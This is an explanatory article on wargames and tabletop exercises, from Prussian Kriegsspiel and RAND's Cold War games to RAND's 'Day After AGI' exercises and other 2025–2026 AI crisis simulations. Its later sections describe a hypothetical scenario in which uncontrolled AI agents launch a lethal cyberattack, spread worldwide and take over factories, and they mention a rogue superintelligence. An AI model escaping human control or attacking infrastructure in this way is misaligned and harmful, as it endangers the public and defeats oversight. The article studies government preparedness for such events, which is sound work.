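# Wargames and scenario exercises on emerging technology and security dilemmas

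## What are wargames and scenario exercises, and why use them for new technologies?

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, and those decisions affect what happens next. Armies and navies have played wargames for two centuries to train officers and test plans. In the 1950s, civilian researchers and government officials began playing less structured games about diplomacy and nuclear crises, and their successors now play games about cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI). A tabletop exercise is a simpler format in which a facilitator leads a discussion and participants in assigned roles respond to a written scenario, usually over a few turns. The scenario is the invented situation, including the facts that participants must accept. A turn is one round of briefing, discussion and decision.

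### Definitions and close relatives

Practitioners disagree about what counts as a wargame. NATO's older definition covered any simulation of a military operation that follows specific rules, data and procedures, which would include a computer running alone. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) required that players' decisions shape events and that events shape their decisions in turn. NATO's handbook has since listed players' decisions, friction and feedback on results as key elements. For academic use, *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) proposed a four-part test, set out in *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022): human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Schneider later told the Hoover Institution, where she runs a wargaming archive, that the test bears little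 relation to what earlier generations called wargames. Her collection includes board games, video games and seminars around a table.

Sources also use "tabletop exercise" differently. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Defense Analysis* (2023), treats it as one type of wargame. The UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, in *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, places it partway along a scale from facilitated discussion to the full adversarial wargame. The scale is the more useful description. At the discussion end, there may be no team playing the adversary, in which case the organisers decide how the adversary responds.

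Suppose a government wants to know how a rival would react if the government suddenly took the lead in a new weapon. An analyst could write a scenario, but the analyst would decide everything in it, including the rival's reaction. A modeller could run a computer simulation thousands of times, but would have to write the rival's decision rules in advance. A game theorist could list each side's options and preferences and work out what a consistent player would choose. A pollster could survey officials one at a time, but the officials would not respond to one another. In a wargame, someone plays the rival and reacts, and the first side has to deal with the consequences. A live military exercise also has people on both sides, but it moves real forces. Relying on human players makes wargames less precise. The Ministry of Defence warns that wargames are qualitative, that no two runs are alike,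 and that a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

These methods can also be combined. A wargame may use a computer simulation to determine who wins a battle, and analysts often use a game to find questions to study later with a model.

### Roles and purposes

Organisers usually group the players into cells, one for each side or function. The blue cell plays one's own side and the red cell plays the adversary. A white cell of organisers controls the game. It introduces new information during play (injects) and adjudicates, which means deciding the outcome of the players' moves by fixed rules, expert judgement or a mix of the two. A facilitator keeps the discussion going and spares the players from having to master the rules. The sponsor commissions or pays for the exercise and uses its results, normally through an after-action report, which records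 what participants discussed and decided and what the organisers conclude from it.

The adjudicators are the easiest of these people to overlook. The Ministry of Defence warns that they can become a "dominant player", and Tecott observes that they often work hurriedly and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go.

Whether a game is good depends on its purpose. A teaching game works if the players leave with better judgement, whatever the outcome of the game. An exploratory game works if it raises questions the sponsor had not thought to ask. To test a hypothesis, organisers must run the game many times and vary one feature between groups. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to choose either experience for commanders or information for commanders as the main aim, and the Ministry of Defence still repeats the advice. Tecott gives an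 example of why. An instructor who wants students to worry more about nuclear escalation may design the game so that escalation comes easily. If a researcher later counts how often players escalated in that game, the count will reflect the instructor's design choices.

### From Kriegsspiel to crisis games

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres and called the result Kriegsspiel, or "wargame". In *Wargaming in Professional Military Education*, Walters (2021) recounts that the son demonstrated it in 1824 to General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, who was against the idea until he watched the game. Müffling then recommended it to the whole army. Helmuth von Moltke, an enthusiast as a young lieutenant, later became chief of staff and made wargaming part of General Staff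 officers' preparation.

The method had reached the US Navy by the 1880s. Between the world wars, the Naval War College paired its indoor games with exercises at sea. Officers used the College's rules to umpire the exercises, and corrected the rules using live tests of how accurate air attacks were. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the College in 1950 that its players had played out the war with Japan so many times and in so many ways that nothing in the real one surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. He may have exaggerated, as a guest speaker praising his hosts, but the Navy did develop carrier and amphibious tactics in these games and applied the lessons in the Pacific.

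Nuclear weapons gave wargame designers a new problem, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had them, and the decisions that mattered would fall to political leaders more than to fleet commanders. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, two departments built rival "Cold War Games". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs their history from the archives. The mathematicians built the first game in 1954. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, under fixed rules and in full view of one another. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb at between 15 and 40 per cent of the target's population, depending on who had already hit whom. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted each player to use no judgement beyond this framework and to behave as "something like an analogue computer".

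RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Area specialists played governments and could attempt any move unless the referees rejected it as unreasonable. They submitted their moves secretly to the referees, who could leak them in full or in garbled form. A committee representing "Nature" added deaths, famines, popular disturbances and inventions, so that players could not assume that governments caused every event. Three senior US diplomats joined the last round, for which thirteen people spent nearly all their time on the game for a month.

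The mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons repeatedly, in one game as an opening move, while the social scientists' players never used them. Emery attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which made players feel how serious their decisions were, and some did describe a crushing sense of responsibility. But the two games also differed in their rules, secrecy, length and types of players, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered. The surviving records do not explain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily.

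The free-form game was the one that spread. One of RAND's social scientists took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the State Department considered using it to train diplomats. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran the Sigma games on South-East Asia in much the same form. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) describes how teams playing the United States, North Vietnam and in some games China sent written moves to a control team of experts, who judged the effects, updated the scenario and asked for the next round. Some people at RAND were not persuaded, and in 1964 three of its researchers, Robert Levine, William Jones and the economist Thomas Schelling, argued over the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in a series of internal drafts. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still open, according to A Horse of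 Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

### Schelling's case for an opponent

The best-known argument for gaming comes from a 1987 essay by Schelling, who won a Nobel prize in 2005. *Thomas Schelling: A Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes the essay. Schelling thought games could produce insights that ordinary analysis could not because of an "impossibility theorem": however rigorous or imaginative, a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He granted that games also motivate people, help them memorise maps and let them try out policies they would not care to propose seriously, but he did not think these benefits explained why analysis could not, in principle, reach the same insights.

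An analyst who works through a crisis alone can consider only the enemy moves that come to mind. In a wargame, the enemy is played by another person, who has different information, wants to win, and will make some moves the analyst would never have thought of. William McCarty Little of the US Navy made this point in 1912, when he attributed the wargame's power to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

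Britain's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, for example, gamed convoy battles from 1942 to 1945. Its staff set out to find how a German submarine would best approach a convoy at night. The games suggested that the submarines were attacking from among the merchant ships, not from outside the perimeter, and this proved correct. Games can also reveal surprises about one's own side. A participant in crisis games of the early 1960s told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, about a game in which American, British, French and German players tried out a new allied procedure. The allies had divided a crisis into stages and agreed beforehand what to do at each. After two and a half days, everyone concluded that the procedure had mainly replaced the argument over what to do next with an argument over which stage they were in.

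Strictly, the theorem is about one person's analysis, and a game is not the only remedy. A frank colleague at a seminar can also mention what the analyst missed, and the Conversable Economist takes the theorem as support for formal models, since writing one down forces an economist to consider causes that might otherwise go unnoticed. Unlike a seminar, a game has an opponent with a motive to look for the gap, and a sequence of moves in which each surprise sets up the next. The opponent may still miss the move that matters. Players at the Naval War College, for example, did not come up with the kamikaze in years of games. Players with the same training tend to miss the same things, which is why the Ministry of Defence warns against filling a game with officers of similar background.

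### The security dilemma, with numbers

Many games on emerging technology concern the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond and all may end up worse off. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet threatened every other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended.

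Two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to race for a new military technology or hold back. Jervis compares two ways they might rank the outcomes. In the table, 4 is the best result for A and 1 is the worst; B's values mirror A's.

| Outcome | Stag hunt: value to A | Prisoner's dilemma: value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
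| A holds back, B races | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the top two rows. A's first choice is to lead in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it is for both sides to abstain. The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

If we treat the numbers as quantities, and *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then in the prisoner's dilemma holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so in a single play A's best choice doesn't depend on its opinion of B. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above one half and racing is better if it is below. A state that is 70 per cent confident that its rival will hold back should do the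 same (3.1 against 2.7), but at 40 per cent it should race (2.2 against 2.4).

The worse it would be to be left behind, the surer A must be that B will hold back too. If being left behind would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, holding back makes sense only if A is more than 87.5 per cent sure of B, so the state with 70 per cent confidence now races. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

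A also has to guess which column B is in. A rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences will race whatever A does, so if A puts the chance of facing such a rival at 60 per cent, *p* cannot exceed 40 per cent and A races. If B reasons the same way about A, both get 2 even though both wanted the outcome worth 4, and each will take the other's programme as proof that its suspicion was right. The prisoner's dilemma is less severe if the two states expect to face the choice repeatedly. Jervis notes that it can then be analysed much like the stag hunt, and expectations about the other state matter there too.

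The arithmetic shows that beliefs about the rival can determine the choice. It cannot predict what real officials will believe after an ambiguous test or an unexplained delay, and it covers only the moves that somebody put in the table. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border, in competition with Russia. Its author ranked three outcomes (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither would build, which a player on the Russian side of a wargame might have proposed.

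### Why new technologies invite gaming

Wargames take a lot of people's time, and Tecott advises against using them when real-world data are available. For a new technology, they usually aren't. Helmer said of nuclear war that a game was a substitute for experiment, because nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories to see what happened. RAND, where he worked, now runs exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and there are no past cases of that to study either. The Air Force Wargaming Institute's *AFWI Wargame Compendium* defines a wargame as a way to generate data that do not yet exist. Those data are evidence of what particular people did in a game, and Tecott calls it a leap to assume that leaders would behave the same way with real cities at risk.

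Even when engineers can describe a device, its effect on a crisis depends on how people perceive it. Commanders may distrust it or trust it too much, and a rival may overestimate it and strike early. The strongest reason to use human players is that technical specifications don't include these reactions, and a model includes them only if the modeller guessed them.

Unclear capabilities are a more awkward reason for using games. The German army between the wars gamed armoured warfare with forces it did not have. Its officers studied the First World War, watched foreign manoeuvres, put the equipment they had seen into map games, and then tried the most promising ideas in field exercises with substitutes for forbidden equipment. The Ministry of Defence traces Blitzkrieg to this work. But the Germans and the US Navy could check their games against real equipment and exercises, such as a foreign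 tank or a practice bombing run. The designers of a game about a technology that nobody has built must decide what it can do, much as RAND's mathematicians decided what a hydrogen bomb would do to a population. The players' reactions may be real discoveries, but they are reactions to capabilities that the designers made up.

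## How is an exercise built and run, step by step?

Designers usually start with a question, then choose a scenario. RAND's Day After AGI exercises are a convenient example because the format is short and RAND has used it many times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these exercises, about a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls.

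The RAND team expects US government policy on AGI to develop through crises rather than mainly in advance, so it wants to know what officials would need when a crisis arrives. After each exercise, the team therefore asks what participants had to work out and what information they looked for, what capabilities they wished they had, and what playbooks (plans prepared in advance for a type of crisis) somebody would need to write and test. The answers are lists, which will not show how likely the crisis is or which policy would work best.

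RAND wanted ideas from many kinds of people to fill the lists, so it designed an exercise that busy people would agree to attend. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. It simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of US departments and agencies agree on what to recommend to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting, and the participants play the other members.

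The exercise has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions, then the facilitator leads a discussion of aims, options and likely consequences. A notetaker records what people say.

The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants must assume that technology, politics and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today, except where the scenario says otherwise. The organisers therefore don't have to describe a whole future world, and officials can draw on what they know about existing agencies. But because the world of the scenario has done nothing to prepare for the new AI, participants are more likely to find the government unprepared. Robot Insurgency was set even closer to the present. RAND first ran it in spring 2025, and its first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026.

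### The earlier Day After exercises

The format comes from a study of nuclear proliferation that RAND carried out for the US Air Force after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, put teams of six to 12 people in the position of advisers to the president and took them through three steps. "The Day Of" presented a critical change, such as the break-up of control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal. "The Day After" was set after the use of a nuclear weapon. In "The Day Before", teams went back months or years and considered what policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. At each step the team produced a decision memo for the president. More than 200 people took part in at least one of the four scenarios, which covered the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia.

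Millot and colleagues considered and rejected several other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, since the team could not draw a random sample. They also rejected a two-sided game, in which some participants would have played the new nuclear power. Each game might have developed differently, making the teams' answers hard to compare, and running the games would have kept the researchers from observing. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but claimed no statistical relevance for their results.

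In 1995 the Pentagon had RAND apply the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a half-day exercise for groups of eight to ten people, each led by a chairman. Two or three groups usually worked in parallel, each revising a draft memo to the president, and compared results after every step. More than 170 people took part between February and June. The first participants were RAND researchers, and later sessions included four-star officers and chief executives.

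The 1996 report is unusually open about how its scenario came about. The team considered four:

- Iran tries to overthrow the Saudi monarchy.
- China attacks Taiwan.
- A Russian crime organisation tries to divert nuclear material to Iran.
- Rebels threaten the Mexican government.

It chose the first, partly because officials already knew the Persian Gulf and partly because RAND could reuse a structure it had tested. A Gulf scenario also seemed less likely than a China scenario to lead participants to discuss American cyberattacks, which the Pentagon had asked RAND to avoid. The designers then added cyber threats step by step while reducing the conventional fighting. Molander and colleagues admit that they deliberately packed the most severe versions of the threats they had come across into one short period. In most groups, participants took the threat more seriously as the exercise went on,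 but the exercise cannot show whether they had learned something true about computer networks or were reacting to so many severe threats in a short time.

The method soon spread beyond defence. Molander, Mussington and Wilson (1998), in *Cyberpayments and Money Laundering*, report on an exercise for the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, with participants from banking, government and academia. The AGI version keeps the two-stage crisis and the advice to the president, but it takes two hours and "The Day Before" is now optional. In autumn 2025 Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per two-hour run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

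### The Robot Insurgency script

Robot Insurgency's designers wanted to study two risks together: a large cyberattack that uses AI, and a loss of human control over AI. They leaned towards loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large, although they acknowledged that nobody knows what form it might take. They left the attacker unidentified in the first turn, which let one script cover both risks.

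| | Turn 1 | Turn 2, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| What participants learn | A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. | Uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories. |
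| What they don't know | Who did it | What the agents want. The agents do not communicate. |
| What they must decide | Whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks | Whether their earlier advice still holds, and what new action to recommend |

The first turn is difficult because participants have to advise the president before they know who launched the attack. If it was China, they might want to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to contain it, and they could hardly do both.

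The second turn reveals who did it and introduces a new uncertainty. Every group gets the same second turn, whatever it recommended in the first. A group that wanted to confront China learns that it suspected the wrong party, but it never has to deal with an angry reply from Beijing because nobody plays the Chinese government. Since the participants' decisions do not change events, Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise and not a wargame in the strict sense.

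The script also settles some technical matters that participants might have disputed. It assumes that the agents can spread worldwide within a week and that investigators can establish within the same week that the agents were responsible. In a real crisis, the quick finding of responsibility might be more surprising than the quick spread, because an investigation could take months and end in disagreement. The government would then remain in something like turn 1.

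### From notes to findings

The notetaker listens for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgement on which the group's decisions depend, such as who launched the attack. A capability is something participants wanted to have available, and a playbook is a plan they wanted already written. The notetaker records both what participants ask for and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from different runs, decide which judgements mattered most and write the after-action report. They identified seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks for Robot Insurgency.

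One discussion produced an entry in each of the three lists. In every run, participants doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines, and they asked whether it could turn off only the most dangerous ones. From this the analysts derived a key issue (what options exist for shutting down specific systems), a capability (targeted shutdown in cooperation with the companies that make and operate the machines), and a playbook (how to shut down vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic harm to residents). The 19 entries therefore overlap and cannot be counted as 19 separate ideas.

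The notetaker's inferences depend heavily on judgement. If a participant complains that nobody knows which robots are connected to the internet, one notetaker might infer a need for a national inventory, and another a need for legal power to demand the information from manufacturers. The analysts also use judgement when they decide what was critical. Their lists mix points that came up in every run, such as a back channel to China, with points that came up in only one, such as the risk that a rogue AI would already have compromised ordinary communications. Smith and colleagues usually say how many runs raised a point, so a careful reader can tell the difference. They do not describe a coding manual, or a check on whether two analysts reading the same notes separately would pick the same issues. In a lecture on wargaming methods, Reddie (2024) lists reliance on rapporteurs and incidental data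 collection among the field's problems.

The categories favour recommendations to do more, because notetakers listen for missing capabilities and unwritten plans. If a participant thought that existing plans were adequate, or that the government should do very little, the remark would not clearly fit any category.

Using the same categories every time makes scenarios easier to compare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) again reports issues, capabilities and playbooks, this time from ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus. RAND plans to look for needs that recur across the series. A capability that participants want in a pandemic, a cyberattack and an economic shock is a better candidate for investment than one they want in only one scenario.

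### Countries, moves and opponents

RAND could have made different choices at almost every point in writing Robot Insurgency, and other designers have done so in their own games. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) compares three games about cyber conflict that differ in most of these choices.

In Island Intercept, players represent the United States and China in a crisis over Taiwan. Using real countries saves a lot of explanation, but players may act out a caricature of Washington or Beijing instead of thinking about the problem. For this reason, the International Crisis War Game, about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, uses invented countries and gives players detailed information about them. But in SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation built by Reddie and colleagues, players still treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and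 the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labeled that way. Whether real or invented countries work better depends on what the exercise is meant to study. RAND names China in Robot Insurgency, so the discussion of who was responsible draws on what American participants already think of China. That helps predict how such people would react, but makes it harder to learn about AI cyberattacks in general.

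Designers also choose between giving players a menu of moves and letting them invent their own. With a menu, the analyst only has to count how many teams chose each option. If 40 teams choose among four options, each option gets ten teams on average, but with 20 options it gets two, and comparisons between groups become very unreliable. This is why Reddie and colleagues warn that more options require larger samples. With open moves, players can propose something the designer never thought of, which was Schelling's reason for gaming, but somebody must later decide whether two differently worded proposals are the same. It is still unclear whether the two methods lead players to similar decisions. The Day After exercises compromise by having participants discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, while allowing them to ask for others. The prepared options probably influence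 the discussion, since it is easier to amend a proposal than to start a new one in a two-hour meeting.

The number of active sides has the largest effect on what organisers can compare. In the International Crisis War Game, each team faces an adversary whose behaviour the designers have scripted, and the team's first-round decisions don't change the second round. Every team therefore responds to the same events, and the researchers can alter one feature of the scenario and look for a difference. However, players may care less about decisions that have no consequences. In Island Intercept, each side has to deal with what the other did in the previous round, so players have more reason to think ahead. But two games can diverge from the first move, and by the third round the teams may face different decisions.

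Once players can affect one another, somebody has to adjudicate. Island Intercept relies largely on fixed rules. Cards list the costs and chances of success of each cyber capability, and an umpire rolls dice. Players can inspect these rules and other researchers can reuse them, but the results depend on the designer's numbers. Experts can rule on moves that the cards don't cover, but two experts may rule differently on the same move. Reddie lists white-cell adjudication among the same concerns. Robot Insurgency needs little adjudication during play because its designers decided the consequences when they wrote the second turn. Their judgement affects the result as much as an umpire's would, but it is nearly the same for every group.

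### Length, roles and records

A two-hour exercise gives 13 people about nine minutes each to speak if they share the time equally, and less after the briefings. An exercise this short mostly collects first reactions and existing expertise, because participants have no time to consult their departments or sleep on a decision. Real crisis meetings can be hurried too, but officials usually have staff to help them and another meeting the next day.

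Other exercises take longer. Brookings and Booz Allen settled on half a day for an event with senior leaders, which gave them time to think but still fit their schedules, according to The National Interest's *Small Wars*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office took a full day in spring 2025 for the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. For comparing military command structures, RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* prescribes a preparation session followed by one or two days with 12 to 24 people. The US research organisation CNA brought 25 people to Honolulu for four days in February 2025 to play a wargame on protecting civilians in a large war.

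Role-play can be light or strict. RAND asks for light role-play, in which participants represent the interests of their assigned post but may depart from them and need not imitate anyone who has held it. This suits people who have had at most two hours' notice of their role, and a cyber expert playing a cabinet secretary can still contribute their expertise. However, a reader of the notes can't always tell whether a remark reflects the post or the person playing it. Strict role-play makes more sense when the subject is conflict within a government, since the players have to disagree as real departments would. It can also teach the players more. RAND analyst Ellie Bartels writes in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), a guide for sponsors, that playing someone else's role teaches people about that person's interests and problems.

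The early Day After teams wrote their decisions in memos. A group revising a memo has to agree on wording, or at least record where it disagrees, and analysts can then compare the memos. Molander and colleagues charted how seven groups chose among the same options in June 1995, from limits on air traffic to cyberattacks on Iran. In the AGI exercises, participants give their advice aloud, and the only record is the notetaker's notes. Talking is quicker, and it preserves hesitation and dissent that a group might leave out of a memo. But analysts then have to decide what the group recommended, and they can easily mistake one confident speaker's view for a consensus.

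### Debriefing and backcasting

At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks participants to review their first response. In Robot Insurgency, they now know that AI agents were responsible, so they can say which of their earlier recommendations would have helped and which would have made things worse. Their answers are useful but biased by hindsight. For example, holding back from blaming China looks wise after the second briefing, even though it would have looked slow if China had been responsible.

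For teaching, the debrief may matter more than the exercise. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives Monopoly as an example of a bad game that can still teach people about business if a good facilitator discusses its failings with them. In research, a debrief cannot make up for a faulty scenario in this way, because correcting what the players believe does not change the decisions already recorded.

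In some runs RAND adds a further step called backcasting, in which participants start from the crisis they have just been through and work out what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it. This is the old "Day Before" step, and it produces proposals for the present. In the 1995 exercises, teams considered new policies, military concepts, research programmes and intelligence work while the problems they had just faced were still fresh.

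Backcasting can also reveal problems with a measure that seemed obviously right during the crisis. When participants in Robot Insurgency faced an attack, they wanted a way to switch off dangerous machines. In two runs, they went back to the time before the attack and considered what it would take to build shutdown switches into a wide range of products. They then raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether the government could work with so many companies.

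A list of recommendations may hide disagreements of this kind. One idea in the 1995 exercises was to protect a minimum set of information systems that the country could not do without. Molander and colleagues sum up the participants' consensus with a quotation: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." Yet their appendix records that one of the seven groups in June thought such a system neither feasible nor affordable. The final recommendation was to assess whether it was feasible, which leaves room for both opinions. A reader who saw only the quotation would not know that one group had disagreed.

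The main limitation of backcasting is that participants know which crisis they are preventing. They have just spent two hours on it and no time on the other crises that the same money might prevent. The exercise also does not test whether their measures would have worked. Organisers could test this by running the crisis again with the measures in place, which takes another group and another two hours.

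### Realism, repetition and cost

Reddie and colleagues describe wargame design as a trilemma between analytical utility (how well a game isolates the behaviour researchers want to study), realism and player engagement. Extra detail makes a game more realistic but introduces more possible explanations for what players do. A very simple game is easier to analyse but may bore players into deciding at random. Realism can also reduce engagement, for example when a player deciding whether to launch a cyberattack must also choose her troops' rations and uniforms.

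Money and people's time limit what an exercise can do. Smith and colleagues' four runs took about 100 hours of participants' time. An organiser could have used the same hours for a single event lasting a day and a half, with eight or nine people, live opponents and consequences that built up. The longer event would show more about how one crisis might develop, but with only one case, nobody could tell which results came from those particular players.

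Four runs are better than one, but they are still few. If 70 per cent of similar groups would raise an issue, the chance that four independent groups would all raise it is 24 per cent (0.7 to the fourth power), so an issue attributed to "participants in all exercises" could still be one that a large minority of groups would never mention. If 40 per cent of groups would raise an issue, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the four would do so (0.6 to the fourth power), and the report would then omit it. Missing an issue is the more serious problem for an exercise meant to collect ideas. The remedy is more runs with different kinds of people, which is a good argument for RAND's short format.

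Bartels recommends several smaller games and studies over one large game meant to answer everything. She warns sponsors, though, that good designers and qualified players are limited in number, that senior leaders can absorb only so many results, and that contradictory findings may simply feed disputes between offices. She also advises designers to explain any changes they make during play and how those changes affect the findings.

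The same advice applies to changes between runs. RAND slightly adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action over the four runs to sharpen the discussion. These changes probably produced better ideas in the later runs, but they could also be part of the reason for any differences between groups' views. Smith and colleagues now propose to give future participants some of what earlier ones asked for, such as a way to trace the attack quickly, and see whether it helps. To find out, RAND would have to keep the rest of the script the same, even where the designers could see how to improve it.

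## What do officials do in a simulated AI crisis?

Officials who play through an AI crisis spend much of their time trying to work out what is happening. They ask who is behind an attack, whether a company is right about what its own model can do, and how bad things must get before emergency measures make sense. They often favour steps that would help whatever the answers are, such as protecting power and water systems or detecting new diseases sooner. They disagree most deeply about China. Some expect the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage, while others worry more about the harm the technology could do to everyone.

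The evidence comes from seven exercises, or series of exercises, held since early 2025. Three are RAND's Day After scenarios. The previous section discussed two of them, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the third, in which China and an American company both seem close to AGI. (Girven said a later report would cover another scenario, Cyber Surprise.) RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. CIGI's workshop with the Canadian government was the earliest of the seven. The other two were American. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up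 to AI cyber wargame with industry* covers a US Army exercise, and in *Red Kraken* the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes a game it organised for members of Congress.

| Exercise | Date | Runs and participants | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI and Privy Council Office, Ottawa | 26 March 2025 | One day; about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | Seven possible AI futures for 2030 |
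| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Two months from spring 2025 | Four runs; 50 people | Rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Published October 2025 | Six runs; the format takes 10 to 16 people | China starts a crash programme for AGI, and a US company claims to have reached it |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Published April 2026 | Ten runs; 119 people | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
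| US Army | May 2026 | One session; executives from 14 technology companies, Army officers and officials, US Cyber Command | AI-driven cyberattacks on Army networks during a Pacific crisis in 2027 |
| RAND Europe and partners | Published July 2026 | Three runs; 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government has backed |
| CSIS | 21 July 2026 | One game; members and staff of two House committees | Cyberattacks on US transport during a Taiwan crisis in 2027 |

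Some participants in the table's exercises were not officials. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One run had only one official among 12 people. The European exercises are the best evidence on what serving senior officials would do. At the Ottawa event, participants read a background paper, then discussed what each future would mean for national security, with no assigned roles and no crisis to manage.

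### Who did it?

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, participants in all four runs argued over who had launched the cyberattack, because they could not both confront China and ask for its help against a rogue AI. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China, so mobilising against China by mistake could lose the government a partner in that case too. Smith and colleagues report that participants across the four runs wanted the United States to invest in faster attribution, and wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was deliberate or accidental.

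In the meantime, participants looked for responses they would not regret whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Better cyber defences fit that description well, but participants would regret isolating a data centre that turned out not to be compromised, and they themselves asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect, they didn't know enough about individual systems, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is much broader than a list of systems to disconnect.

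In every run, participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. But not knowing who attacked is a reason to wait, and four two-hour discussions cannot show which kind of uncertainty would have more influence in a real crisis.

Participants learned in the second turn that rogue agents were responsible, and in all four runs they wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. People at the Ottawa workshop considered using the same weapons against a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. According to CIGI, they acknowledged that destroying the world's electronics would cause mass starvation and social collapse.

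Participants in Robot Insurgency also disagreed about what to ask of the public, a subject that came up in two runs. Some wanted a form of civil defence in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. They agreed only that the government would need an effective message, whichever policy it chose.

In Viral Uplift, an accident releases an AI-generated virus and starts a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that participants debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. A government can watch the threat actors if AI mainly helps people who already have the skills to make such weapons, but restricting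 the models becomes more attractive if AI gives those skills to too many people to watch. Participants also worried that restrictions would harm science and commerce.

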